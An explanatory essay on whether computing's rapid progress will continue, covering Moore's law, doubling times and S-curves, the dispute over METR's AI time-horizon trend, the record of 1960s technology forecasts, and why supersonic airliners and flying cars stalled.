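# Punctuated progress in computing: can the pace of the last fifty years be expected to continue?

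## How is the pace of progress in computing measured?

For more than fifty years computers have improved at a rate few other technologies have matched. The usual shorthand for that rate is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny electronic switches that do the computing) on a chip doubles about every two years. Many forecasts about artificial intelligence assume that roughly this pace will continue. In the 1960s many people made the same assumption about the speed of travel, and expected supersonic airliners and flying cars, which never became ordinary transport. The question is whether computing will keep its pace, level off as travel did, or advance in bursts with slower stretches between them, and the answer depends a good deal on what one measures.

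### What people count

Transistors per chip is the best-known measure, but it only indirectly reflects what users want from a computer. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, is closer to what a user notices. Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar buys. Energy efficiency is the number of operations per joule, which matters for battery-powered phones and for data centres with a fixed power supply. Software needs a different measure, algorithmic progress, which is how much better methods reduce the computation needed to produce a given result, such as a sorted list.

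Even a simple-looking measure involves choices. In his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?*, Jim Gray (1999) multiplied operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, then divided by the price of the system over three years. By that definition, price-performance doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that. Gray attributed the yearly doubling to hardware that improved by 60% a year and software that improved by 40%. He also reported that speed and price-performance on a fixed task, sorting data, had both doubled yearly for fifteen years. But sorting records reflect both faster machines and better programs. Isolating the effect of the software would require running the old and new programs on the same machine.

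For a long time the hardware measures rose more or less together. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022) calculates that, before 2000, each generation of processors had clocks about 40% faster and used its extra transistors for designs about 41% better, which together nearly doubled performance (1.4 × 1.41 ≈ 2). In practice, more transistors meant more speed until around 2005, when smaller transistors stopped using proportionally less power (the end of Dennard scaling). Clock speeds have risen very slowly since then, while transistor counts kept rising. Manufacturers used the new transistors for extra processor cores, which help only with work that can be split into parallel parts.

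Energy efficiency improved at yet another rate. Jonathan Koomey, who tracked it back to the age of vacuum tubes, first estimated that it doubled about every 1.5 years. By Zhang's account, he revised the doubling time to 2.6 years in 2011. The pace of computing therefore depends on what is measured, and two people who disagree about whether it has slowed may both be right if they are referring to different quantities.

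### Doubling times

If a quantity takes a time T to double, then over a time t it grows by this factor:

growth = 2^(t/T)

Growth is exponential when T stays constant. Small differences in T turn into very large differences in the total:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over 10 years | Growth over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 59% | about 100 times | about 10 billion times |
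| 2 years | 41% | 32 times | about 34 million times |
| 3 years | 26% | about 10 times | about 100,000 times |

Lengthening the doubling time from two years to three makes the total gain over fifty years more than 300 times smaller. At the slower rate, the 34-million-fold gain would take seventy-five years instead of fifty. Growth would still be 26% a year, which few industries ever sustain for long. Zhang recalls that Gordon Moore, after whom the law is named, said in 2003 that doubling times would lengthen but chips would still outpace almost every other industry.

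Many writers, including Gray, misquote the doubling time in Moore's law as eighteen months. That figure comes from David House, Moore's colleague at the chipmaker Intel, who was estimating chip performance rather than the number of transistors on a chip. As the table shows, confusing the two figures changes a fifty-year projection by a factor of about 300.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the doubling time from the total growth. Zhang reports that processor performance rose about a thousandfold in the twenty years before 2005. That is about ten doublings, or one every two years. When two improvements multiply, their yearly factors do too. Gray's 60% for hardware and 40% for software give 1.6 × 1.4 = 2.24, a little more than the yearly doubling he reported.

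Researchers now calculate doubling times for AI too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series from an organisation that tests AI systems, gives each system a "time horizon": the length of task, in human experts' working time, at which the system succeeds half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares AI trends with Moore's law. It reports that the time horizon doubled about every seven months in 2019–2025, and describes this as systems becoming "over three times more capable each year". The arithmetic is right (2^(12/7) is about 3.3), but it applies to the length of the task. Whether a system that can handle a three-hour task is three times as capable as one that can handle a one-hour task depends on how capability is defined.

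### Moore's observation and its revision

In 1965, Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, explained that adding components to a chip lowers the cost per component until defects spoil so many chips that the cost rises again. At the time, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had roughly doubled each year, and Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his trend line through five data points, from 1959 to 1964.

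Progress fell only one doubling short of the ten Moore had forecast. By 1975 Intel, which he had since co-founded, was preparing memory chips with about 32,000 components, as the lithography specialist Chris Mack recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law*.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke down the growth in chip complexity to see how much of it could last. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959, or sixteen doublings in sixteen years. Moore attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and about 32 to finer lines, which together make 640. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in design, mostly to engineers wasting less of the chip's surface. He expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking, but a new type of memory chip already left almost no wasted space, so he expected at most another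 factor of four from design. He therefore suggested that the rate would fall to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. His figures roughly support this, since a factor of 640 in sixteen years is a doubling every 1.7 years.

Moore forecast the new slope correctly, but the change came earlier than he expected. The new memory chips were too sensitive to natural background radiation, and Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, shows that the bend came almost at once, so component counts ran below the revised forecast. Mollick argues more broadly that Moore's law is a series of different laws that replaced one another under the same name. Moore first counted components at the lowest cost, then those on the most complex chips then available, and by 1995 only those on memory chips and processors. His 1975 graph has no points for 1965 to 1968, because no product of those years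 came close to what the factories could make. Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, reprinted the graph without that context in two widely read articles in 1977, and readers took it for an unbroken record.

The measured pace still depends on what one counts. For memory chips, IEEE Spectrum gives a doubling time of about 18 months for components per chip, while Mollick finds 26 months for transistors per square millimetre. A larger chip can hold more components without packing transistors more densely.

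Moore called his law an observation and a projection, and told Courtland (2015), in *The law that's not a law*, "It's not a law in any real respect." Unlike a law of physics, it held only because companies kept building new factories and hiring engineers. Mack and Mollick both describe it as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because firms planned their products around the expected rate for fear that competitors would reach it first. That probably made progress steadier than the technology alone would have done. Physics also helped, since for decades a smaller transistor was also faster and cheaper and used less power, a combination that Moore said he did not see in many other technologies.

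### S-curves, and why they look exponential at first

No physical quantity can double forever. The standard formula for growth that starts fast and then levels off is the logistic function, whose graph is an S-curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint, at which the curve reaches half the ceiling, and k sets the early rate of growth (the early doubling time is 0.69/k). Long before the midpoint the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve almost coincides with the pure exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing the S-curve by that exponential gives a simple result:

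S-curve ÷ exponential = 1 − y/L

At 1% of its ceiling, the S-curve lies 1% below the exponential, and at 10% of its ceiling it lies 10% below. With a two-year doubling time, a 10% shortfall is a delay of less than four months, which is easy to miss when products appear at irregular intervals and differ in quality. Only about six years later, the S-curve reaches its midpoint, where it is half the exponential. Someone who looks only at the early part of the record has almost no way of knowing which curve it follows.

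Fitting an S-curve by computer does not solve this problem. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, cites the view that no estimate of the ceiling is reliable before the curve reaches its midpoint. It adds that fitting programs tend to place the ceiling too early and too low, especially when the data are noisy.

A dispute over METR's time horizons shows the difficulty. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the horizons of fifteen leading models and found that its midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their curve matched the data much more closely than METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives each doubling equal weight, whereas they fitted the horizon itself, so the few most recent models dominate the fit. They claimed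 only that the data alone could not rule out a plateau.

METR objects that growth has shown no sign of slowing, and that on the left side of an S-curve, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. But that uncertainty also means a nearby ceiling can't be ruled out. The evidence so far is against the early midpoint. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that the next model released after the analysis did not follow the flattening curve. This is evidence against the ceiling that curve predicted, but growth could still level off at a higher one.

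A series can also flatten because of how progress is measured. A test score cannot exceed 100%, so scores must level off however fast the systems improve. METR chose to measure task length partly to avoid that limit, but it still needs tasks long enough to challenge the systems. Since May 2026, it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

### What "punctuated" means

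The word "punctuated" comes from evolutionary biology. In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed the theory of punctuated equilibrium as an alternative to the view that evolution is slow and even. The theory holds that a typical species changes little for most of its existence, and that most change happens in geologically brief episodes when new species branch off. By analogy, punctuated progress in technology comes in bursts separated by slower stretches. The analogy is loose, because computers keep improving during the slower stretches.

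Zhang applies the comparison to whole classes of computer, such as supercomputers, personal computers and phones. Each class stays fairly stable for ten or fifteen years while a cheaper or more efficient class develops and eventually competes to replace it.

Whether progress looks punctuated depends on the time scale. According to Mollick, a new generation of memory chips typically arrived every two to three years, with four times the capacity of the last. Capacity rises in steps when plotted by the month, but over thirty years it is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Successive technologies that each follow an S-curve can likewise combine to produce nearly steady exponential growth. The term "punctuated" is more useful for changes in the doubling time that last for years. In that sense, Gray's figures show two accelerations in about a century, and Moore's 1975 revision marks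 a slowdown.

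## What did forecasters of the 1960s expect, and how much of it happened?

### Curves that turned vertical

Four years before Moore's first forecast, the American rocket engineer G. Harry Stine extended curves in much the same way, with speed as his main example. His *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961) starts with people in 30,000 BC, who could walk at 4 miles per hour and run at 10. By his figures, horses reached about 30 miles per hour by 2000 BC and ships about 40 by 1800. Trains went from 10 in 1830 to a reported 128 in 1905. Aeroplanes went from 30 in 1903 to twice the speed of sound in the early 1950s, after which rockets became the fastest vehicles.

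Each kind of vehicle sped up quickly and then levelled off near its practical limit, but a new kind that worked on a different principle always carried the record further. The line over the top of several such S-curves is an envelope curve. Stine's bent upward even on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line, so the doubling time itself was shrinking. The simplest curve that behaves this way is a hyperbola:

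y(t) = C / (T − t)

Here C is a constant and T is a date. y doubles each time the time left until T halves. If T is 1982, a doubling that starts in 1961 takes ten and a half years, the next takes just over five, and y doubles infinitely many times before 1982. Stine gave no formula, but his curve turned vertical in 1982, by which time he expected vehicles carrying people to reach "near-infinite speeds". He admitted that he had no idea how they would do so, and concluded that a major scientific breakthrough must be only a few years away.

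Stine had some reason for confidence. By his account, officers at the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew a speed curve in 1953 to persuade the service that space flight was close, and used it to predict that a machine would reach orbital speed late in 1957. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, by Kevin Kelly in The Technium, retells the story as a case where a curve correctly predicted what experts got wrong. Both accounts were written after Sputnik, but Stine worked closely with a former chief of that office and was in a position to know.

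The 1957 date also depended on which machines the officers counted. Kelly gives 60 km/h for the Wright brothers' aeroplane in 1905 and 1,215 km/h for the record in 1953, which is a doubling about every eleven years. At that pace, aircraft would not have reached orbital speed, roughly 28,000 km/h, until about 2003. The curve reaches that speed in 1957 only if it bends upward or includes rockets. German V-2 rockets had already flown at more than 5,000 km/h in 1944, so Kelly's remark that none of the technology for space flight existed in 1953 goes too far.

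Even so, the curve did better than most expert opinion. The preface to Stine's essay collects several timetables from the years just after Sputnik, including two that *Look* magazine compiled from the views of scientists and other well-informed people:

| Forecast | Person in space | Space station | Person on the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. M. Levitt, planetarium director, soon after Sputnik | 1968 | 1980 | about 2000 |
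| *Look*, early 1958 | 1970–80 | none given | 1990s |
| Stine, at about the same time | 1967 | 1970 | none given |
| *Look*, January 1960 | by end of 1961 | 1970 | 1967–69 |
| What happened | 1961 | 1971 | 1969 |

Within two years, *Look* moved its predicted date for the Moon landing about 25 years earlier, and the new date was right. In 1961, Stine had good reason to think that forecasters were usually too cautious.

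No crew has traveled much faster than Apollo 10's, which reached almost 25,000 miles per hour on its way back from the Moon in May 1969. Stine had complained that most laymen draw a curve that levels off from the present onward, but in 1969 that curve would have been correct for the top speed of human travel. An envelope curve rises only as long as new kinds of vehicle keep arriving, and we can't tell from the curve whether another will.

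Stine thought the curves for many other trends were also becoming vertical. He expected that one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces by 1981, that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents, and that the Earth would run out of room for its population early in the 21st century. A year earlier, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a curve of this type to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates. They reported in *Science* that the curve would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

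That day has now passed. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact date was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, adds that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold the population down before then. He read a vertical curve better than Stine did, because a trend that would reach infinity on a certain date has to break before then, and the break can just as well be a slowdown as a breakthrough.

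The same essay also extrapolates progress in computers. Stine put the human brain at four billion neural circuits and thought that by 1970 engineers might build as many into one large computer, or into many smaller ones linked together. He was too early, since even in 1975 four billion components would have taken about 125,000 of Intel's best memory chips. But the Cray-2, a 1985 supercomputer, had about 17 billion memory cells. Estimates for the brain have since risen to about 86 billion neurons, and counting parts is a poor way to judge whether a machine can think. Still, Stine's forecast of the number of components was off by fifteen years at most, while his speed forecast is no nearer to coming true now than it was in 1969.

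### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

Unlike Stine, who was writing for science fiction readers, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener were professional forecasters. Kahn had made his name as a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, and in 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute, which turned to long-range forecasting a few years later. His and Wiener's 1967 book, *The Year 2000*, lists 100 technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

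Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, went back to the list once the century was over. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the procedure. Eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo", a remarkable prediction that had come true
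2. "Okay", a good prediction that had come true
3. "Not Yet"
4. "Oops", just wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining. The futurist Andy Hines was surprised by the low score and graded the list himself. He found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and that another 25% had come close.

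Accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright divided the forecasts into nine, which Bell Labs' summary of the paper lists as transport and infrastructure, aerospace, health, materials, defence, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, lifestyle, and computers and communication. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, while no other field got above about half. Albright argues that forecasters of computing had a trend to follow, because in 1967 the technologies behind it were already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which helped to keep the trend going.

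The nine fields average only eleven forecasts each, so a few changed verdicts could move a field's score considerably. The computing forecasts may also have been easier, since many companies already used computers in 1967, whereas nobody had put a person into hibernation. But the gap is wide, and *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots came true more often than those about other technologies, though its data could not explain why.

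Muehlhauser concludes from the 45% success rate that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that for each of their 100 main forecasts a responsible expert would argue "a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser considers a charitable reading, in which "a great likelihood" meant only something like 65–90%, but rejects it because of a second list in the same book. Kahn and Wiener called the 25 "less likely" innovations on that list "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which means odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If the 100 main forecasts were more likely than those, each must have had a probability above 83%.

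Muehlhauser attaches three caveats. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same forecasts, so there is no baseline for how hard they were. Many of the forecasts are vague, and the judges disagreed widely over some, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". And Kahn and Wiener said elsewhere in the book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. The missing baseline makes their skill hard to judge, since 45% could be a good score on a hard list. It matters less for judging their confidence, which he takes from the odds they gave themselves.

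Transport was one of the fields where the forecasts did poorly. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the British economist John Kay (1998) checked a 1967 article version of the forecasts against the world thirty years later. The Hudson Institute had expected "personal flying platforms" and inexpensive transport that needed no roads. It also expected "super helicopters and giant supersonic jets" for longer distances, and travel between planets. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, but only a small fleet flew, and personal flying machines never became ordinary transport. Kay observed that a traveller usually crossed the Atlantic by ocean liner in 1939 and could cross it by jet in six hours in 1969. In 1999 the flight was essentially the same, with more comfortable seats.

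The Institute did far better on electronics. Kay credits it with predicting high-speed data processing, fax machines, instant electronic banking, pagers and perhaps even "two-way pocket phones". But it didn't foresee how small and cheap computers would become, or that people would own them. It pictured people at terminals connected to a giant central machine.

### Forecasts that were too low

Others in the industry made the same mistake, and it threw their numbers off by more. In 1968 the electronics company RCA, which then made computers, reportedly predicted that the United States might have as many as 220,000 of them by 2000. The figure deserves some caution because it comes second-hand from *Prediction Problems*, a collection of failed forecasts that also repeats some famous quotations of doubtful origin. RCA reportedly reasoned that computers were so large, expensive and hard to operate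 that only organisations with trained staff would want one, which was plausible at the time. *Prediction Problems* compares this with a Mercedes-Benz study from about 1900, which supposedly put world demand for cars at no more than a million because there would not be enough chauffeurs.

The United States had about 200,000 computers by 1975, according to History of Information's *200,000 Computers are Operating in the U. S.*, so it nearly reached RCA's figure for 2000 in seven years. At the end of 2000 it had 168.84 million, more than 750 times RCA's figure, according to an industry count quoted in *Number of Personal Computers in the US*. The number doubled about every 2.6 years from 1975 to 2000, but nearly all the machines in 1975 were mainframes and minicomputers, while most of those in 2000 were personal computers. RCA wrongly assumed that no new kind of computer would appear. Stine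 made the opposite mistake about vehicles, assuming that a new kind was bound to appear.

One 1968 forecast of how many computers people would buy was hundreds of times too low, but another from the same year was far too optimistic about how fast the machines would improve. *Third-Generation Computer Trends*, a review for RAND (Boehm 1968), predicted that computers would be 200 times faster and 500 times cheaper by 1975. A 200-fold gain in seven years is a doubling every eleven months. Gray's doubling time for that period implies only about an eightfold gain in price-performance.

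Kelly quotes Moore's recollection of a similar muddle among chip executives in 1964. Asked to look about ten years ahead, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments forecast that the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year (a gate is a small circuit that performs one logical operation). Harry Knowles of Westinghouse said that a single wafer, the silicon disc that is cut into chips, would hold 250,000 gates. Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Together, the three forecasts absurdly implied that the whole industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000.

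The industry achieved what Knowles predicted, although Moore had thought him ridiculous. Hogan was close after adjusting for inflation and wafer size. Haggerty, whom Moore had thought perceptive, gave the only figure about demand, and it was far too low. As with RCA, the error was in judging how much computing people would use once it became cheap.

### Was computing the exception?

Kay concluded that people had wrongly generalized from electronics to the rest of the world. He argued that anyone in 1966 who extended past trends in transport, materials, medicines and ways of living would have expected far more change than happened, and would have underestimated change in only one area. He also pointed to productivity, which grew more slowly in the United States and most other developed countries in the 25 years after 1970 than in the 25 years before.

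The American economist Robert Gordon has made the fullest case for this view. He calls the hundred years up to 1970 "the special century" because electricity, running water, cars, aircraft and modern sanitation all spread during that time. He measures innovation by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that doesn't come from extra workers or equipment. In Prospect's *The end of economic growth*, he writes that this productivity has grown since 1970 at barely a third of its rate from 1920 to 1970. Scientific American's *Despite What You Might Think, Major Technological Changes Are Coming More Slowly* (2019) summarises his argument and describes computing power as the only notable exception.

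Part of Gordon's explanation is that some improvements can happen only once. Physics Today's *Is innovation inevitably slowing down rendering economic growth prospects dismal* quotes his example of transport speed, which rose from 6 miles per hour by horse to 550 by Boeing 707. That is about six and a half doublings. A quantity that follows Moore's law doubles that many times in thirteen years, which suggests how unusual computing has been.

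The Australian economist John Quiggin reached a similar view in a 2005 book review, later republished as *Singularity review repost* (Quiggin, 2012). He wrote that technological change outside computers and the internet had "slowed to a crawl". The book had taken six weeks to reach him from its American publisher, about as long as it would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. A haircut took as long as it had a century earlier. He judged that recent biotechnology had produced nothing to compare with penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

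Quiggin thought the rest of the economy could speed up too. He noted that technical progress in communications jumped from 4 or 5% a year to about 70% around 1990, when the industry went digital. Whether faster progress spreads further depends on how buyers respond to falling prices. If a 10% fall in the price of computing leads people to buy more than 10% more of it, computing takes up a growing share of the economy and speeds up overall growth. If they buy less than 10% more, its share shrinks and its progress matters less and less to overall growth. Quiggin thought the response was slightly above that 10% threshold. JW Mason replied, in a comment on the republished review, that the dollar value of all the computers in the United States had risen only 3% between 2001 and 2011, while the official index of their quantity, which counts a better machine as more computer, had risen 133%. Most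 of that decade's progress went into better machines for about the same money.

One reply to all three economists is that official statistics miss gains in quality, such as how much better a car or a television was in 2000 than in 1970. Kay accepted that this was plausible, but noted that it could explain away a slowdown only if the statistics miss much more improvement now than they did before 1970, when they also missed a great deal.

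Medicine is a stronger counterexample to the idea that little has changed. The age-adjusted US death rate from heart disease has fallen by about two-thirds since 1970, and in 2020 companies developed effective vaccines against a new virus in less than a year. Yet the overall pace fits Gordon's account, since American life expectancy rose by about 21 years in the first half of the twentieth century and by about 9 in the second.

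The claim that everything but computing has slowed looks weaker when more recent progress in the slow fields is included. Around 2009, Kelly cited solar panels and batteries as technologies that improved steadily but much more slowly than chips. Over the next decade, the prices of solar panels and lithium-ion battery packs each fell by more than 80%. Kay's 1998 list of failures included battery-powered road transport and "relatively effective appetite and weight control". Electric and plug-in hybrid cars now make up more than a fifth of new car sales worldwide, and in 2021 US regulators approved semaglutide, a drug that reduces appetite, for weight loss. Both forecasts came true about two decades after Kahn and Wiener's deadline of 2000, so they still count as misses.

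## Why did airliners stop getting faster, and why are there so few flying cars?

Airliners got faster for about thirty years and then stopped, although engineers knew how to build much faster ones and in Europe did so. These are approximate cruising speeds for some leading types:

| Entered service | Airliner | Cruising speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | Ford Trimotor | 100 mph |
| 1936 | Douglas DC-3 | 200 mph |
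| 1947 | Douglas DC-6 | 310 mph |
| 1958 | Boeing 707 | 550 mph |
| 1970 | Boeing 747 | 560 mph |
| 1976 | Concorde | 1,350 mph |
| 2011 | Boeing 787 | 560 mph |

From the Trimotor to the 707, airliner speed increased by a factor of 5.5 in 32 years, doubling every thirteen years. Continuing that trend past 1958 gives about 1,400 mph for 1976, the year Concorde entered service at 1,350 mph, so the forecasters of the 1960s were about right on the next step. But the same trend reaches orbital speed in 2023, while today's airliners typically fly at 550–600 mph, no faster than the 707 (Sampson, 2026, *FAA sets out noise-based certification path for supersonic flight over the US*).

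### The American supersonic transport

*Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974) describes how people in industry and government came to see a supersonic transport (SST) as the obvious next step after the first jets. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde together. In June 1963, a day after the American airline Pan Am ordered Concordes, President Kennedy announced a government-backed programme to build a better aircraft.

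In *The Supersonic Transport as an Instrument of National Power* (1966), Donald Hackney, an Air Force officer who had worked in the supersonic transport (SST) programme's management office, put development at $1–1.5 billion, against $200–300 million for a large subsonic jet. He still thought the country could have its SST "at no cost to the taxpayer", because sales would repay the government with interest.

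The sales forecasts were weak from the start. *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* (1980), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes two early studies that found no direct economic case for an SST. Both were done for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, which was also running the programme. Further studies for the agency raised the market estimate from between 25 and 125 aircraft to 500 by 1990, and eventually to more than 800. By 1971 airlines and one leasing company had reserved 122 aircraft for $22 million, or about $180,000 each, and had put another $59 million at risk in the programme. The government would have recovered its money only when the 300th aircraft was delivered.

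Boeing won the design competition at the end of 1966 with the 2707, a titanium aircraft meant to carry almost 300 passengers at 2.7 times the speed of sound. Its wings were designed to pivot, so that they could extend straight out for landing and sweep back for speed. The pivoting mechanism added 25 tons, and according to the magazine Airways, the aircraft could have carried almost no payload with it. Boeing gave up the pivoting wing in 1968 and started on a smaller design with a fixed wing.

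The noise was harder to design away. For six months in 1964, military aircraft flew faster than sound over Oklahoma City so that the FAA could see how people reacted. The flights produced 1,253 sonic booms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). By the end, about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with eight booms a day. Boeing concluded that the 2707 would have to stay below the speed of sound over land, which removed about a third of the trips in the original market estimates.

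In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 203 to end funding for the American supersonic transport (SST), and the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring it. The programme had cost about $1 billion, and no American SST had flown. Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress and concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental objections would have been enough alone. Members' recollections of why they voted are not the best evidence, but the margins were small enough that either group of objectors could have decided the result.

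### Concorde

Concorde began carrying passengers in January 1976. It flew at about twice the speed of sound and crossed from London to New York in three and a half hours, half the usual time. The Soviet Tu-144 flew earlier but carried passengers for only about seven months.

Concorde failed badly as a business. British estimates in the late 1950s put its development cost at $165 million to $265 million, but the final cost was $3.25 billion. Sales forecasts had ranged from 100 to 500 aircraft. Only 14 entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France, which were owned by the two governments that had paid for its development. Nine sold for $80 million each, and the airlines got the other five for almost nothing. Development alone cost about $230 million for each of the 14 aircraft, nearly three times the sale price.

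British Airways later made an operating profit on its Concordes, so there was a small market for supersonic seats once somebody else had written off the cost of the aircraft. National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) reports that most flights were half-empty. A crash near Paris in 2000 killed 113 people, air travel slumped after the attacks of September 2001, and both airlines retired the aircraft in 2003.

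### What made speed so expensive

The physics comes first, because most of the cost follows from it. Well below the speed of sound, air has time to move out of an aircraft's way. Close to Mach 1 it does not, and shock waves form that carry energy off and add to the drag. In level flight the wings must produce lift equal to the aircraft's weight, so:

drag = weight ÷ lift-to-drag ratio

A long-range subsonic jet has a lift-to-drag ratio of about 17. Concorde's was about 7.5 when cruising, so it had more than twice as much drag for its weight and needed more than twice as much work to carry each ton a mile. Jet engines are more efficient at Mach 2, which offsets some of the extra drag, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Summary of Findings*, an improved successor to Concorde would still have burned at least 1.5 to 2 times as much fuel per seat-mile as a subsonic aircraft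 of the same size.

This is also why airliner speeds levelled off at about Mach 0.85. Going slightly faster burns a lot more fuel and saves only a few minutes. In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, designed to fly close to the speed of sound, but cancelled it the next year, blaming rising fuel costs and the slump in air travel. Much of the research went into the 787, which flies at the ordinary speed and burns less fuel.

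Air also heats up when a fast aircraft brings it to a stop. The temperature at the nose, in kelvin, is roughly:

T(nose) = T(air) × (1 + 0.2 M²)

The faster an airliner flies, the hotter its nose gets. In air at −56°C, a subsonic airliner's nose reaches about −25°C, Concorde's reached about 117°C and the Boeing 2707's would have reached about 260°C. Ordinary aluminium alloys weaken well below 260°C. Bell puts the limit at 1,450 mph for aluminium aircraft and close to 2,000 mph for titanium ones, but titanium was harder to work and in 1957 cost about $30,000 a ton, roughly fourteen times as much as a competing steel alloy. The Concorde team accepted the lower speed and used aluminium. The Americans wanted to beat Concorde, so they had to learn to build an airliner out of titanium.

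Airlines could also get more work out of an aircraft by making it bigger. Without that option, there might have been enough demand to cover the costs of flying faster. An airliner's hourly output is its number of seats times its speed. Concorde, with 100 seats, produced about 135,000 seat-miles an hour. A Boeing 747 with 366 seats produced about 205,000 at less than half the speed, and without the extra drag. The Office of Technology Assessment found that nearly all the gains in productivity since the first jets had come from size.

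Most passengers preferred saving money to saving time. In 1997 a return ticket from New York to London by Concorde cost about $8,000, more than thirty times the cheapest fare. Concorde saved about seven hours over the round trip, so someone who would otherwise have bought the cheapest ticket paid more than $1,000 for each hour saved. People who could afford that could instead buy a comfortable seat on a slower aircraft and sleep or work during the flight.

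Law also played a part, but one that is easy to exaggerate. The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973, two years after Congress had ended the 2707. People also feared that exhaust from hundreds of SSTs would thin the ozone layer and cause skin cancer. *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* judged in 1980 that the evidence had been preliminary and the fears overblown, but they influenced the debate in 1971. Supersonic flight was legal over the Atlantic, on one of the busiest and richest long-distance routes in the world, and Concorde still could not repay its cost there. A larger legal market would have spread the development cost over more aircraft, but each would have burned just as much fuel.

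The later attempts failed for similar reasons. In the 1990s NASA put $1.3 billion into research with Boeing and other firms on a supersonic aircraft for about 290 passengers. Airways reports that NASA delayed the project indefinitely in 1998 because existing technology could not meet its noise targets, and shelved it a year later.

### Flying cars

Flying cars have a longer history than supersonic airliners. In February 1951 the cover of *Popular Mechanics* showed a man pushing a small helicopter into his garage, and by the 1960s professional forecasters expected personal flying machines too. Working ones already existed. The American engineer Moulton Taylor flew his Aerocar in 1949. It was a small car that towed its wings and tail as a trailer, and the driver could attach them in a few minutes. Federal regulators certified it in 1956. A manufacturer agreed to mass-produce it if Taylor could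 find 500 buyers, but he found only about half that many, and six were built in all.

The Aerocar needed a runway, so its owner still had to drive to an airfield. A machine that takes off from a driveway must hover, and hovering takes a great deal of power. The minimum is:

P = √(W³ / 2ρA)

W is the weight, ρ the density of air and A the area the rotors sweep. For a machine weighing 1,100 kg with a ten-metre helicopter rotor, P is about 80 kilowatts. With rotors small enough to fit over a parking space, about 8 square metres, P is about 250 kilowatts. Real machines need more because of losses. An ordinary car uses perhaps 15 to 20 kilowatts on a motorway. Small rotors also have to push the air down faster, which makes more noise and a stronger wind underneath. A suburban street has room only for a compact machine, so a designer can't use the larger rotors that would make it reasonably quiet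 and economical.

Safety is another obstacle. A car that breaks down can stop at the side of the road, but a flying car in the air can't. Private flying in the United States has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, while American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 2.4 million hours at 35 mph. Private flying is therefore more than twenty times as dangerous per hour. That is the rate for pilots who have had at least 40 hours of training and mostly stay on the ground in bad weather, whereas commuters would want to fly in the dark and the rain.

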